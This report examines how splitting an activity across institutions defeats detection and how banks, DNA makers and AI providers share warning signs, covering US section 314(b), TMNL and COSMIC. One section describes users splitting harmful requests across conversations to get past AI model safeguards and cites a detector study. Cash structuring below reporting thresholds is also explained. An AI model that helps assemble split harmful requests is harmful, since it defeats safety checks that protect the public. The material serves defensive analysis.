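# Sharing warning signs between institutions to detect requests split across them

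## How splitting defeats checks made by one institution at a time

Banks, companies that make DNA to order and companies that sell access to AI models all check their customers' activity for signs of misuse, each within its own systems. A person can therefore try to escape notice by dividing one suspicious activity among several institutions or accounts, so that no single one shows all of it. This is splitting, and the part that any one institution sees is a piece. An obvious remedy is pooled detection, in which institutions look for misuse in their combined records or warnings. But antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another, privacy law limits what they may do with customers' data, and rivals often distrust each other. Some institutions have pooled what they see despite these obstacles, and others have proposed ways to do it. The simplest example of splitting involves the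 American rule on cash deposits.

### Three deposits of $9,000

A US bank must file a currency transaction report with the government when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation since, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The threshold was still $10,000 in the mid-August 2026 text of eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

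Suppose a customer wants to deposit $27,000 in cash without triggering a report. A single deposit would trigger one. So would three deposits of $9,000 on the same day at three branches of the same bank, if the bank knows they come from one person. The aggregation rule counts a bank and all its domestic branches as one institution, which must treat the three deposits as a single transaction of $27,000. But if the customer takes $9,000 to each of three different banks, each bank records only its own $9,000 and owes no report, and none has a record of the full $27,000.

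US law calls this structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986, and it is illegal whatever the source of the cash. The statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (U.S. Code), covers anyone who structures a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions" to evade the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person breaks another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the reports, explained in answers to banks' common questions that transactions can count as structuring without exceeding $10,000 at any single bank on any single day (FinCEN, 2025).

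The offence thus covers deposits split across several banks, but each bank has to add up only the deposits it receives. The aggregation rule depends on what a bank knows, and a bank does not have its competitors' ledgers.

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the government about suspected crime, when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and they have reason to suspect that the customer designed it to evade the rules. A $9,000 deposit is well above that minimum, so each of the three banks would have to file a SAR if it suspected evasion, but a single deposit gives it very little reason to. FinCEN told banks that a deposit close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. Even two such deposits at one bank can be innocent. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900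 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, and warns against assuming that structuring has occurred. The bank should look into the account's history first.

This example may soon become obsolete, because the reporting threshold may rise. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had told lawmakers that senior Treasury officials might take steps to raise it. A January 2026 amendment to the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set it at $30,000, and a committee sent the bill to the full House in March (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 1799*, 2026). At that threshold, the customer could deposit all the cash at once without a report, but a larger sum divided among more banks would raise the same problem.

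### DNA orders and AI tasks

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of check run by companies that make DNA to order. A company compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from pathogens and toxins, and it verifies who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes scientific sense. Both checks concern the order the company has received. If someone divides a dangerous sequence among several companies, each may receive a fragment that looks harmless. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) notes that each company has no way of knowing that others are supplying the rest.

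A maker can look for requests split across its own orders. Rose and colleagues list a recommendation that makers line up short sequences within and across a customer's orders, much as a bank adds up deposits across its branches. This check doesn't cover orders placed with other makers, so they list a separate recommendation that someone build infrastructure for makers to securely share the orders they have flagged.

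Someone who wants help that any AI provider (here, a company that sells access to a model) would refuse can split the work into ordinary-looking requests and make them in separate conversations. An AI agent without a memory system starts each conversation with no information from the earlier ones, while the user keeps everything from them. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) studied this tactic for conversations that all belong to one user. They found that splitting made misuse succeed more often on average, though not with every model. They also ran several detectors on 336 test scenarios. The detector that judged each conversation separately was right 96.2% of the time when it raised a flag, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks.

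That figure comes from a setting that favours the defender, because one company held all the conversations and a single user ID linked them. Isak and Dressman leave the case of users with several accounts to future work. When the conversations are split across three providers, no company has all of them.

### Sums, sequences and answers

Cash is the easiest of these to put back together. Anyone with all three deposit slips could add them up and compare the total with the legal threshold. The crime still requires proof of purpose, but investigators can use the total to decide where to look. Cash also tends to come back to a bank, because its owner usually wants it in an account. FFIEC notes that a bank can sometimes recognise signs of structuring that took place elsewhere, for instance when a customer deposits a batch of money orders with consecutive numbers.

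Buyers assemble DNA fragments in their own laboratories, where the makers can't see them do it. But the makers keep a record of the sequences ordered, and the sequence of concern is often known. A screener who had all the fragments could compare them with that sequence and see how much of it they cover. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*, argue for judging short fragments this way, alongside other fragments in the same order or in other orders. Their proposed measures include the fraction of a gene or genome covered and evidence that the fragments are meant for assembly.

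Answers from an AI model cannot be added into a total, and often there is no reference text to compare them with. In the problem Isak and Dressman study, the harmful whole exists only in the attacker's possession, so a defender cannot inspect it and must reconstruct it. Their detector, Magnet, does this with a checklist, written by experts, of the components that each kind of harm requires. A language model marks which components the answers in each conversation supplied, and the marks accumulate under the user's ID. The detector raises a flag once *k*/*n* reaches a chosen fraction, where *n* is the number of components on the list and *k* is the number of different components the user has so far. Asking twice for the same component therefore leaves *k* unchanged.

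Somebody has to write the list in advance, so Magnet cannot recognise a combination that no expert has thought of, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge. A bank, by contrast, can add up cash without a theory of what it is for. Many components will also be useful to people who never combine them. The difference between cash and components also affects what institutions would have to tell each other. Three banks could expose the $27,000 by sharing a name, a date and an amount, but AI developers would probably have to share some description of what the customer asked for and received. That would reveal much more about the customer, and perhaps about the developers' own safeguards.

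### Four steps to catching a split activity

Institutions in a sharing scheme can catch a split activity only if, between them, they notice a piece, link it to the pieces that others hold, judge the combination, and act on that judgment.

To notice a piece of a split request, an institution needs some reason to treat it as more than routine. In the bank example, a teller might hear the customer ask how much cash triggers a report. The bank can then pass on a signal, which is any item that one institution gives another as a possible sign of misuse, such as an account identifier, a payment detail or a description of behaviour.

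Linking means establishing that activity in two places belongs to the same person or group. It can be hard even inside one bank. After a ruling about one person who owned three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and account, FinCEN issued guidance on when a bank must add together the cash transactions of businesses under common ownership. Some institutions that file the reports told GAO that the rules on adding up related transactions were unclear. Linking is harder between institutions, and the difficulty varies by industry. Identity checks are common in finance, but the DNA industry has not yet standardised them, according to Rose and colleagues. For AI accounts, Isak and Dressman suggest studying payment instruments, device fingerprints and network addresses as more robust links than a user ID. Several people may also be working together, which the legal definition of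 structuring expressly includes.

Then somebody must judge what the linked pieces amount to. A shopkeeper who banks with three institutions for ordinary business reasons could make the same three deposits as the customer with $27,000 to hide. Flagging the shopkeeper would be a false match, in which an innocent customer comes under suspicion because someone wrongly linked separate pieces of activity or wrongly read them together. The shopkeeper's deposits would be wrongly read together, whereas a bank that takes two customers with the same name for one person wrongly links their activity. Combining activity too freely doesn't help investigators either. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports covering unrelated people were of no use to them.

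The last step is to act on a match. A bank can file a suspicious activity report, and a DNA maker can refuse the order. In the system that Baum and colleagues describe, the maker declines to produce a matching sequence unless the customer has authorisation for it. A bank's report about a deposit may still help investigators weeks later, because the money has left a trail. But an AI provider cannot take back an answer, so a match that arrives after it has given out the last piece can only help with what the person does next.

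A scheme that is bad at one of these four steps catches little, even if it is good at the other three. Even if each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, all four succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

### Sharing after suspicion and sharing before it

Schemes differ most in when institutions share information. In sharing after suspicion, an institution passes information on only once it suspects a customer. American banks do this under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which protects them from liability if they keep to its conditions. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* that one benefit listed in FinCEN's June 2026 fact sheet is being able to share information about repeat offenders who move between institutions to evade detection.

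This approach exposes few customers, since most people never attract suspicion. But it starts only when one bank becomes suspicious, and splitting works by making each piece look unremarkable. Suppose each of the three banks has a 5% chance of finding its own $9,000 deposit odd, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 14%. In the other 86% of cases, no bank sends a signal, so the banks never try to link the pieces or judge them together. Real splitters are often careless, which would raise the 5%, but data would be needed to show by how much.

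In sharing before suspicion, institutions combine ordinary records to find patterns that none of them would suspect alone. They link all the records they can and check the combinations, so the $27,000 is found even if no teller notices anything. But this requires pooling the records of every customer. Nearly all of these customers are innocent, and each record could produce a false match, which also makes the legal objections stronger.

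SecureDNA, the system that Baum and colleagues describe, is designed to limit what sharing reveals. Every DNA order would go through a shared check in cryptographically scrambled form, which would reveal to the shared database which controlled fragments had appeared and very little else about the orders. If most makers took part, a log of those fragments over time could be used to detect a controlled sequence whose parts had been ordered from different makers. Because the log would link orders only by their contents, it could not by itself distinguish one buyer from two unrelated laboratories working on the same virus. Somebody would still need other information to help determine which orders were connected and whether they were suspicious.

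### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on whether sharing warning signs between institutions works comes from operating records, experiments, theory and legal texts, and none of these can replace the others.

Records of working schemes show what institutions were willing to do, such as how many joined and what they passed on, and sometimes what investigators concluded from it. They seldom show how much the schemes missed, because nobody has a count of the splitting that went unnoticed. A rise in reports could reflect better detection, more crime or greater caution among banks. Secrecy makes the schemes even harder to assess, since a bank is not allowed to disclose even that a particular suspicious activity report (SAR) exists.

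In an experiment, researchers create the split activity themselves, so they can count the misses as well as the hits, but they cannot be sure that real offenders behave the same way. Isak and Dressman tested two kinds of harm and assumed an attacker who uses only one account and does not adapt to the detector. Their percentages are good evidence that checking conversations one at a time misses a lot, but weaker evidence of how much of that rival companies would catch by sharing warning signs.

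Theory can show what follows from certain assumptions, such as how reliable linking must be for pooled records to be useful. Determining whether an actual bank or AI developer meets those assumptions requires other evidence.

Legal texts set out what institutions may share, what they must report and when they are protected from lawsuits. They don't show whether institutions use their permission to share. The ban on structuring covers deposits spread over several banks, but the three banks in the example still have no report to file.

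## The record of US banks: sharing suspicions under section 314(b)

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives those three banks a lawful way to compare what they know. The section lets financial institutions tell one another about activity they suspect may involve money laundering or terrorism. Congress passed the act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The programme opened in September 2002, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's audit *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017). Joining is voluntary, and members don't have to answer one another's questions.

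### The conditions for legal protection

Under the July 2026 text of the federal rule, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, an institution is eligible if US rules require it to run an anti-money-laundering programme and FinCEN has not excluded institutions of its kind. Eligible institutions include banks, casinos, money services businesses, securities brokers, insurers and dealers in precious metals, according to FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020). A bank with questions about a customer's cash can therefore ask a casino as well as another bank.

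An eligible institution must first notify FinCEN that it intends to share information. The notice lasts a year, and the institution must file a new one to continue sharing after that. Before sharing, it must also take reasonable steps to check that the other party has filed a notice. FinCEN keeps a searchable list of participants for this purpose.

The recipient may use the information only to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to accept or keep a customer or carry out a transaction, and to comply with other anti-laundering rules. It may not, for example, use a warning about a rival's customer to offer that customer a cheaper loan. Each institution also needs procedures to keep the information secure and confidential, but the ones it already has under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, are enough.

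An institution that meets these conditions gets the safe harbor, so the people it names cannot hold it liable for sharing the information or for not telling them that it did. It loses that protection if it skips the notice or the check, or misuses what it receives.

Even a careful bank may have to defend itself against a lawsuit. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent three decades as an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, said that customers can always sue if they believe a bank wrongly disclosed their information. He added that no court has yet tested the safe harbor.

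### From one bank's question to a joint report

Suppose a teller at the first of the three banks hears the customer with $27,000 ask how much cash triggers a report, and the bank opens an investigation. Its ledger shows only the $9,000 deposited there, not the other two deposits, so it has to work out which other institutions to ask. It might find a lead in the account's history, such as a regular transfer from an account at the second bank.

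The first bank checks that the second is on FinCEN's list, then sends it the customer's name and the date and amount of the deposit, and asks whether it has seen anything similar. It can do this by telephone, since the rules do not require a written request. The second bank searches its records and finds its own $9,000 deposit.

The second bank may still decline to reply. But if the question gives it reason to suspect laundering, and the usual conditions for a SAR apply, it must file one. A deposit that had looked routine may therefore require a report only because of another bank's question. If the activity is ongoing and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement.

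Suppose the second bank does reply, and its records show payments to an account at the third. The third bank gets the same question and finds the last $9,000 deposit. The three banks can now file a joint SAR, a single report that describes all three deposits, totaling $27,000. FinCEN suggests that institutions consider a joint SAR when they have found suspicious activity together and one report would be the most efficient way to tell law enforcement.

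Section 314(b) leaves the ban on disclosing SARs fully in force, so banks sharing information under it may not reveal a SAR that one of them has filed alone. FinCEN's guidance on sharing with foreign institutions, *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025), explains that the ban protects the facts behind a report much less strictly. A bank may share deposit slips, account details and alerts from its monitoring software. It may even share a cash log with an obvious pattern of structured deposits, although an experienced reader would guess that a SAR had followed. It may not share the SAR itself or a memo recording the decision to file one. It also may not disclose that it did not file a SAR, because its silence in other cases would then reveal that it had filed.

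Institutions that are considering a joint SAR, or have filed one, may discuss it freely among themselves. So the first bank can propose a joint report to the others, but it cannot tell them that it has already filed its own SAR on the same customer.

The government can also connect reports from different banks. Suspicious activity reports from all institutions go into one database, and an investigator who searched it for the customer's name could find three separate reports as easily as a joint one. But without the banks' conversation, the second and third banks would have had no reason to write theirs.

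Sharing can also lead to fewer reports. If the customer is the shopkeeper with three ordinary business accounts, the other banks may have invoices or a long history of similar deposits that explain the cash. With this information, an institution may conclude that activity which first looked suspicious needs no SAR, which FinCEN counts among the programme's benefits.

### How the permission has widened

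The statute names money laundering and terrorism, and banks have long worried about how much else it covers. In 2009, FinCEN issued guidance saying that banks could share information about transactions they suspected of involving the proceeds of certain listed crimes. Cautious banks were still unsure whether they had to identify the crime, or the proceeds, before sharing information.

FinCEN withdrew that guidance in December 2020. Under the fact sheet that replaced it, a bank needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the information relates to activity that *may* involve money laundering or terrorism. The bank does not have to trace criminal proceeds or firmly conclude that the activity is suspicious. It can also share information about attempted transactions, such as when a customer takes their cash back and leaves after the teller asks for identification.

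The 2020 fact sheet also made it easier to form associations. An association is a group made up entirely of eligible institutions, and it can share information under the same safe harbor as a single bank. FinCEN confirmed that the members could set one up by contract, without creating a company, and that a business that is not a financial institution, such as a compliance software firm, could run it. An association can help detect splitting because it can put a question to many members at once. The first bank in the example needed a lead to find the second, but a customer who keeps the three accounts completely separate leaves none. Few institutions had organised themselves this way, however. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* shows six associations among the more than 7,000 participants at the end of 2020.

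FinCEN issued another fact sheet on June 12, 2026, this time mainly about fraud. The U.S. Treasury announced that institutions may share information about suspected fraud with any other eligible institution, and gave examples such as video footage, IP addresses and several accounts with similar identifying details. *Beyond AML*, an account of the fact sheet by the law firm Sidley, adds alerts from monitoring systems and decisions to open or close accounts. Institutions may share all this while the activity is still under way.

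Another part of the fact sheet is more directly relevant to splitting. According to the OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bank may share information even if it has no reason to think the information concerns any of the recipient's customers, accounts or transactions. A bank can therefore warn many others without knowing which of them the person might approach. Sidley points out that the recipients can use these warnings in their own monitoring before the person contacts them.

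The legal argument for including fraud is that fraud offences are among the crimes whose proceeds can be laundered, so a bank that suspects fraud also has grounds to suspect laundering. Lawyers disagree about how much the new fact sheet changes. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that the fact sheet states unambiguously that the safe harbor covers fraud and explains the legal reasoning. Stipano considered the fact sheet largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier position. He was not sure a court would agree that fraud is covered, since the statute protects sharing about suspected laundering and terrorist financing.

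Banks seem to share some of that doubt. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the fact sheet and then asked Congress to remove the remaining legal uncertainty. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. The OCC and two other regulators have endorsed it in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) and in a letter from the FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits. Their endorsement should reassure banks about inspections, but it does not bind a judge who hears a customer's lawsuit.

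The fraud question matters less for the $27,000 in cash, because a bank that sees someone avoiding cash reports can reasonably suspect laundering, which the safe harbor has always covered.

### When a piece is abroad

The safe harbor is poorly suited to schemes that cross borders. If the customer took the third $9,000 to a bank in another country, that bank would usually not meet the US definition of an eligible institution. Sidley notes that a US bank may share information with its own foreign affiliates for permitted purposes, but the safe harbor doesn't cover that sharing unless the affiliate itself qualifies.

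FinCEN's September 2025 guidance confirms that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on financial reporting, does not generally forbid a US bank from sharing customer and transaction records with foreign institutions, as long as the bank does not reveal whether a SAR exists. The first bank could therefore send the foreign one its deposit slip. But it would have to make sure that federal privacy laws, state laws and the other country's laws also allowed this, and the guidance does not address any of those. A bank's lawyers would also value protection from lawsuits much more than confirmation that one law does not forbid the sharing.

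### How many institutions take part

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,200 registered institutions. A year earlier, FinCEN (2025) counted more than 6,100, alongside about 324,000 institutions and others that file reports of any kind. Dividing the 6,100 by the 324,000 gives a misleadingly low participation rate of under 2%, because the 324,000 includes filers that are not financial institutions and could not join.

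The inspector general used a better comparison, with the compulsory programme under section 314(a), which requires institutions to search their records for people whom law enforcement agencies suspect of terrorism or money laundering. At the end of 2012, about 4,000 institutions had taken part in the voluntary programme, or 18% of the more than 22,000 that had taken part in the compulsory one. In fiscal year 2025 the compulsory programme had 13,887 institutions, so the 7,200 in the voluntary one were about 52% of that number. Part of the increase is due to the fall in the number of institutions in the compulsory programme. The two groups may also differ somewhat in membership, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

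If a splitter chose three institutions at random and half of all institutions had registered, all three would be registered only one time in eight. At least two would be registered half the time, and two are enough to reveal $18,000. Real coverage is probably better for most customers, because the financial system is concentrated. The ten institutions that file the most SARs filed about 45% of them in fiscal year 2024, but a count of registrations gives each of them the same weight as a small credit union. However, a person trying to escape notice does not have to choose banks at random.

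Bank regulators gave the inspector general several reasons why institutions did not take part. Some worried that they would fail to meet the exact terms of the safe harbor or would break privacy laws. Some small banks believed, wrongly, that other institutions were always obliged to share information. One regulator also described a fear that a competitor would use what it learned about a customer's finances to win that customer's business. The rule forbids that use, but the bank that shared the information would have trouble proving a violation.

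Those interviews date mostly from 2012 and 2013, and FinCEN has addressed several of the complaints since. Registrations rose to almost 5,500 by December 2015, an increase FinCEN credited to a new fact sheet and its director's speeches. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) gives 7,790 registrations, but the figures for the next two years were both well below that. Some of the variation may come from institutions that forgot to renew, since a registration expires after a year.

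### What the SAR counts show

FinCEN encourages institutions to mention section 314(b) in the narrative part of a SAR when shared information contributed to it, and counts the SARs that mention it. The figures below are for calendar years up to 2020 and fiscal years after that.

| Period | Institutions citing 314(b) in a SAR | SARs citing 314(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,033 | 14,997 |
| 2019 | 1,236 | 15,861 |
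| 2020 | 1,523 | 17,384 |
| FY 2023 | 1,300 | more than 26,400 |
| FY 2024 | 1,693 | 48,223 |
| FY 2025 | more than 1,690 | more than 65,480 |

The number of SARs citing the programme grew about two and a half times between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, while the total number of SARs rose only from 4.6 million to 4.8 million. Sharing therefore became more common before the 2026 fact sheet. It is still rare, since SARs citing the programme made up about 1.4% of the total in 2025. The number of institutions that cited it was less than a quarter of the number registered, which suggests that many registrants seldom use their permission to share. Some probably share without mentioning the programme in a SAR, or share information that clears a customer and so produces no SAR.

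The count also includes SARs whose filers learned nothing from the programme. FinCEN describes two common routes to a SAR that cites 314(b). In one, the filer asked another institution for information during its own investigation. In the other, the filer received a question, looked into the customer and found something to report. For 2019, FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* explains that the first group includes cases where the other institution never responded and the filer relied on its own assessment.

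The second route matters most for detecting splitting, because it can begin with a bank that had noticed nothing. FinCEN's count combines the two routes, so it cannot show how often one bank's question exposed a piece that another had missed.

Banks use the programme against structuring. In 2020, 2,417 of the SARs that cited 314(b), or about 14%, were marked as structuring. But a structuring SAR may describe deposits at one bank, at several branches or at several banks, and only the last kind needs sharing between institutions. Institutions filed about 1.3 million structuring SARs in fiscal year 2023, more than 500 times the number that cited 314(b) in 2020, and the difference in years is too small to explain that gap.

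There is even less evidence about what investigators gained. FinCEN gives annual awards to law enforcement teams that made good use of financial reports. Officials analysed eight SARs citing section 314(b) from the 2021 nominations and 13 from the 2020 nominations. All of these SARs indicated that the bank's investigation had benefited from another institution's answers. The schemes included drug trafficking, investment fraud and laundering through trade. These examples show that sharing can contribute to a successful prosecution, but not how often it does, because agencies chose which cases to nominate.

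Nobody has measured how many split schemes section 314(b) catches, or what share it misses. The inspector general found that FinCEN asked law enforcement how useful the compulsory programme was, but did not ask institutions how useful the voluntary one was. More broadly, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured things like how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently communicate the results. A bank that caught a splitter with a competitor's help might therefore never find out whether its SAR led to an investigation.

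FinCEN could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by adding a box to the SAR form to record whether the filer had suspected the customer before another institution contacted it. The answers would show how many pieces sharing had revealed, but still not how many every institution had missed.

### Starting from a suspicion

The more basic objection is that no bank sends a question until it suspects something. If each of the three banks has a 5% chance of suspecting something, better rules on sharing cannot help in the 86% of cases where none of them suspects anything.

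Defenders of the programme can reply that a weak suspicion is enough. A bank needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the activity may involve laundering, and it can now share an alert from its monitoring software without waiting for an investigator to reach a conclusion. If acting on weaker signs gave each bank a 20% chance of noticing its deposit, at least one would notice about 49% of the time, instead of 14%. But the banks would also flag many more shopkeepers, some of whom could lose their accounts.

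Repetition also makes detection more likely, because someone with a steady supply of cash has to keep depositing it, and every deposit is another chance for a teller to notice. If each deposit has the original 5% chance of raising suspicion, independent of the others, ten rounds of three deposits would give about a 79% chance that at least one bank had become suspicious. Under the 2026 guidance, that bank can warn the rest immediately, and they can watch for the same name or device. Sharing after suspicion is therefore useful against offenders who come back, but much less so against someone who needs to succeed only once.

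A lower threshold also creates a problem of volume, because a bank without a lead has to send its question to everyone. The compulsory programme, which also asks everyone, shows how many responses this can produce. In fiscal year 2025, law enforcement agencies asked institutions to search for 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine each. Some of these will have been false matches. Investigators told the inspector general of responses in which the name was right but the social security number was wrong. Still, asking everyone about a named suspect evidently turns up a lot of information that no single institution could see.

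But agencies can make those requests only in significant cases, and only after trying other ways of getting the information. Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the same year, about 700 for every name in the compulsory searches. If banks sent every suspicion strong enough for a SAR to all participants, the number of searches would grow by a similar factor. Sharing the weaker suspicions that might expose careful splitting would add many more searches. Software could do much of the matching, but bank employees would have to review the results.

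Under the 2026 guidance, a bank may now use section 314(b) to share information that has no known connection to the recipient's customers, but it still needs a reason to connect that information with possible crime. It is unlikely to have such a reason for every cash deposit. If none of the three banks finds its $9,000 deposit unusual, none can share its record under section 314(b), and the banks can see the $27,000 total only if they have some other legal basis for combining ordinary transactions.

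## The record of pooled bank monitoring in the Netherlands and Singapore

In July 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up a joint company, Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), to search their payment records together. The five Dutch banks combined ordinary transactions until European law restricted the arrangement. In Singapore, six banks have exchanged information since April 2024 on a platform called COSMIC, but only about customers who have shown warning signs. Both schemes go further than section 314(b), under which American banks mostly question one another case by case.

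### How TMNL combined payments

The Dutch government argued for joint monitoring because criminals often keep money at several banks to stay unnoticed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of a government statement. TMNL was meant to look for unusual patterns that no single bank could spot. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* put the five banks' combined traffic at 9.8 billion payments a year, or 27 million a day.

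TMNL covered a smaller share of that traffic because it began with business customers. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Ropes & Gray, 2020) describes a plan to cover all payments by companies with Dutch accounts at the five banks and expand later. The banks expected the first alerts by June 2021.

Each bank pseudonymised its records before sending them, replacing names and account numbers with codes. The same account always had the same code, so TMNL's software could follow money from bank to bank without identifying the customers. When the software found an unusual pattern, TMNL alerted the banks concerned, which could match the codes to customers and investigate.

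Suppose the customer with $27,000 in cash owns three small companies, each with an account at a different bank. Each company deposits $9,000 as if it were the week's takings, then pays the money to a fourth company at a fourth bank. The first three banks each see a modest deposit and an ordinary business payment. The fourth sees three incoming payments but not the cash behind them. The combined records show three similar cash deposits ending up in one account within days.

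Payments also make linking easier. A transfer record identifies both accounts, so nobody has to decide whether two customers with similar names are the same person. If the three companies never paid each other or anyone in common, TMNL would need another link, such as a shared owner.

TMNL supplemented the banks' own monitoring. Most banks' systems rely on fixed rules, and about 95% of their alerts are false alarms, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*. If a joint system flagged one in a million of the five banks' payments, it would produce about 27 alerts a day. If 95% of those were also false alarms, one or two a day would be worth pursuing. Seeing both ends of a payment might reduce the share of false alarms, but a larger pool of records also contains more coincidences.

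An alert could be useful without strong evidence of wrongdoing, because Dutch banks report *unusual* transactions and the government's financial intelligence unit decides which of them are suspicious. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* relays the finance minister's explanation that the Netherlands deliberately chose this low threshold so that banks would not have to investigate each case in depth.

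### What TMNL said it achieved

The public case for TMNL rests mainly on its operators' own opinions of it. In 2023, TMNL said that it made banks better at detecting unusual transactions and could uncover patterns that would otherwise go unnoticed (AML Intelligence, 2023). The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* reports that the banks were still describing the approach as having substantial potential in July 2024. That is a modest claim for a scheme that had been running for years.

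TMNL could not easily offer firmer evidence because, ACAMS reported, the banks would not tell it the results of their investigations, to avoid tipping off suspects. Under that arrangement, TMNL could count the alerts it sent but could not tell which had exposed launderers and which had flagged innocent businesses. Even with those results, measuring the benefit of pooling would have required working out what each bank would have found alone. Simulations of laundering, such as Project Aurora, can compare pooled monitoring with each bank working alone.

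### The privacy objections and Article 75

TMNL searched the payments of every company in the scheme, nearly all of them innocent, and of anyone who did business with them. Critics objected to both the volume of data and the role this gave the banks. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* described the complaint that the banks were acting as detectives, when the law had made them gatekeepers who report what they happen to see. The codes only partly address this, since the banks could reverse them whenever TMNL raised an alert.

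The government had proposed a bill that would expressly allow banks to monitor transactions jointly and to outsource the work. The Dutch data protection authority opposed it, warning in 2022 of mass surveillance by banks. But the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation ended TMNL in its original form. In February 2024 the newspaper Financieel Dagblad revealed that the joint approach did not comply with the regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. That July the banks decided to wind down TMNL's operations because its model was incompatible with the new rules (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

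The Paypers presented the same decision as an adaptation, reporting that the banks were studying whether they could apply the technology to a subset of the data and give customers more privacy. A year later, in *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), the consultancy Projective Group counted TMNL among the failed initiatives, though it thought the EU rules offered more room for banks to work together.

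That room comes from Article 75 of the regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. The *Annual report 2025* (2026) of FIU-the Netherlands, the country's financial intelligence unit, calls the whole package one of the biggest transitions of recent years. Article 75 allows banks and other businesses with anti-laundering duties to form "partnerships for information sharing". Public authorities can join, and a partnership can cross borders, which the American safe harbor handles poorly.

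Members may exchange customers' identity details, transactions and risk factors, as well as their own risk analyses and suspicions, where this is strictly necessary for their anti-laundering duties. But they may do so only for certain customers:

- those whose behaviour or transactions are associated with a higher risk of laundering or terrorist financing, as EU or national risk assessments identify it;
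- those in situations where the regulation already demands extra checks, such as dealings with politicians;
- those about whom a member needs more information to decide whether the risk is higher.

TMNL had no such filter. It took in every company with an account, including those that met none of these conditions.

Before it starts, a partnership must also assess its effect on privacy and notify its members' supervisors, who check its safeguards and consult data protection authorities where relevant. Each member keeps a record of what it shares, and must make its own assessment before turning a customer away based on another member's information. Members may share results produced by algorithms only if people have adequately overseen the process.

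None of this requires a bank to suspect a particular customer. If a national risk assessment rated cash-heavy businesses as high-risk, banks could argue for pooling the records of all such businesses, which might include the three companies in the example. Supervisors would have to accept that such a broad pool was "strictly necessary", and nobody will know how they interpret that phrase until partnerships start applying. A splitter whose companies looked low-risk to every bank would probably stay outside the pool.

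### COSMIC: three thresholds before sharing

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed COSMIC with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. The Edge Singapore reported an estimate that these six banks hold more than 90% of commercial banking for small and medium-sized businesses. The platform was designed to detect criminal activity split across banks. MAS (2024) told parliament that criminals exploit the information barriers between banks by opening or controlling accounts at several of them.

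It covers only three kinds of crime in commercial banking: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. An individual who took cash to three banks would normally fall outside these categories, but someone who did it through shell companies could fall within the first.

A bank can share information only after it sees red flags, and what it may do depends on how many it sees. The Paypers' *MAS to launch an information sharing platform for banks in Singapore* reported that a bank may *request* information about a customer from other participants once the customer's red flags cross a set threshold. At a higher threshold, the bank should *provide* information to banks with links to the case without being asked. A bank that has filed a suspicious transaction report, Singapore's equivalent of a SAR, and has decided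 to refuse or drop the customer can also issue an *alert*, which puts the customer on a watchlist for the other participants.

MAS sets the flags and thresholds in a private directive to the banks, so launderers cannot stay just below them as they can with the published American threshold of $10,000. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

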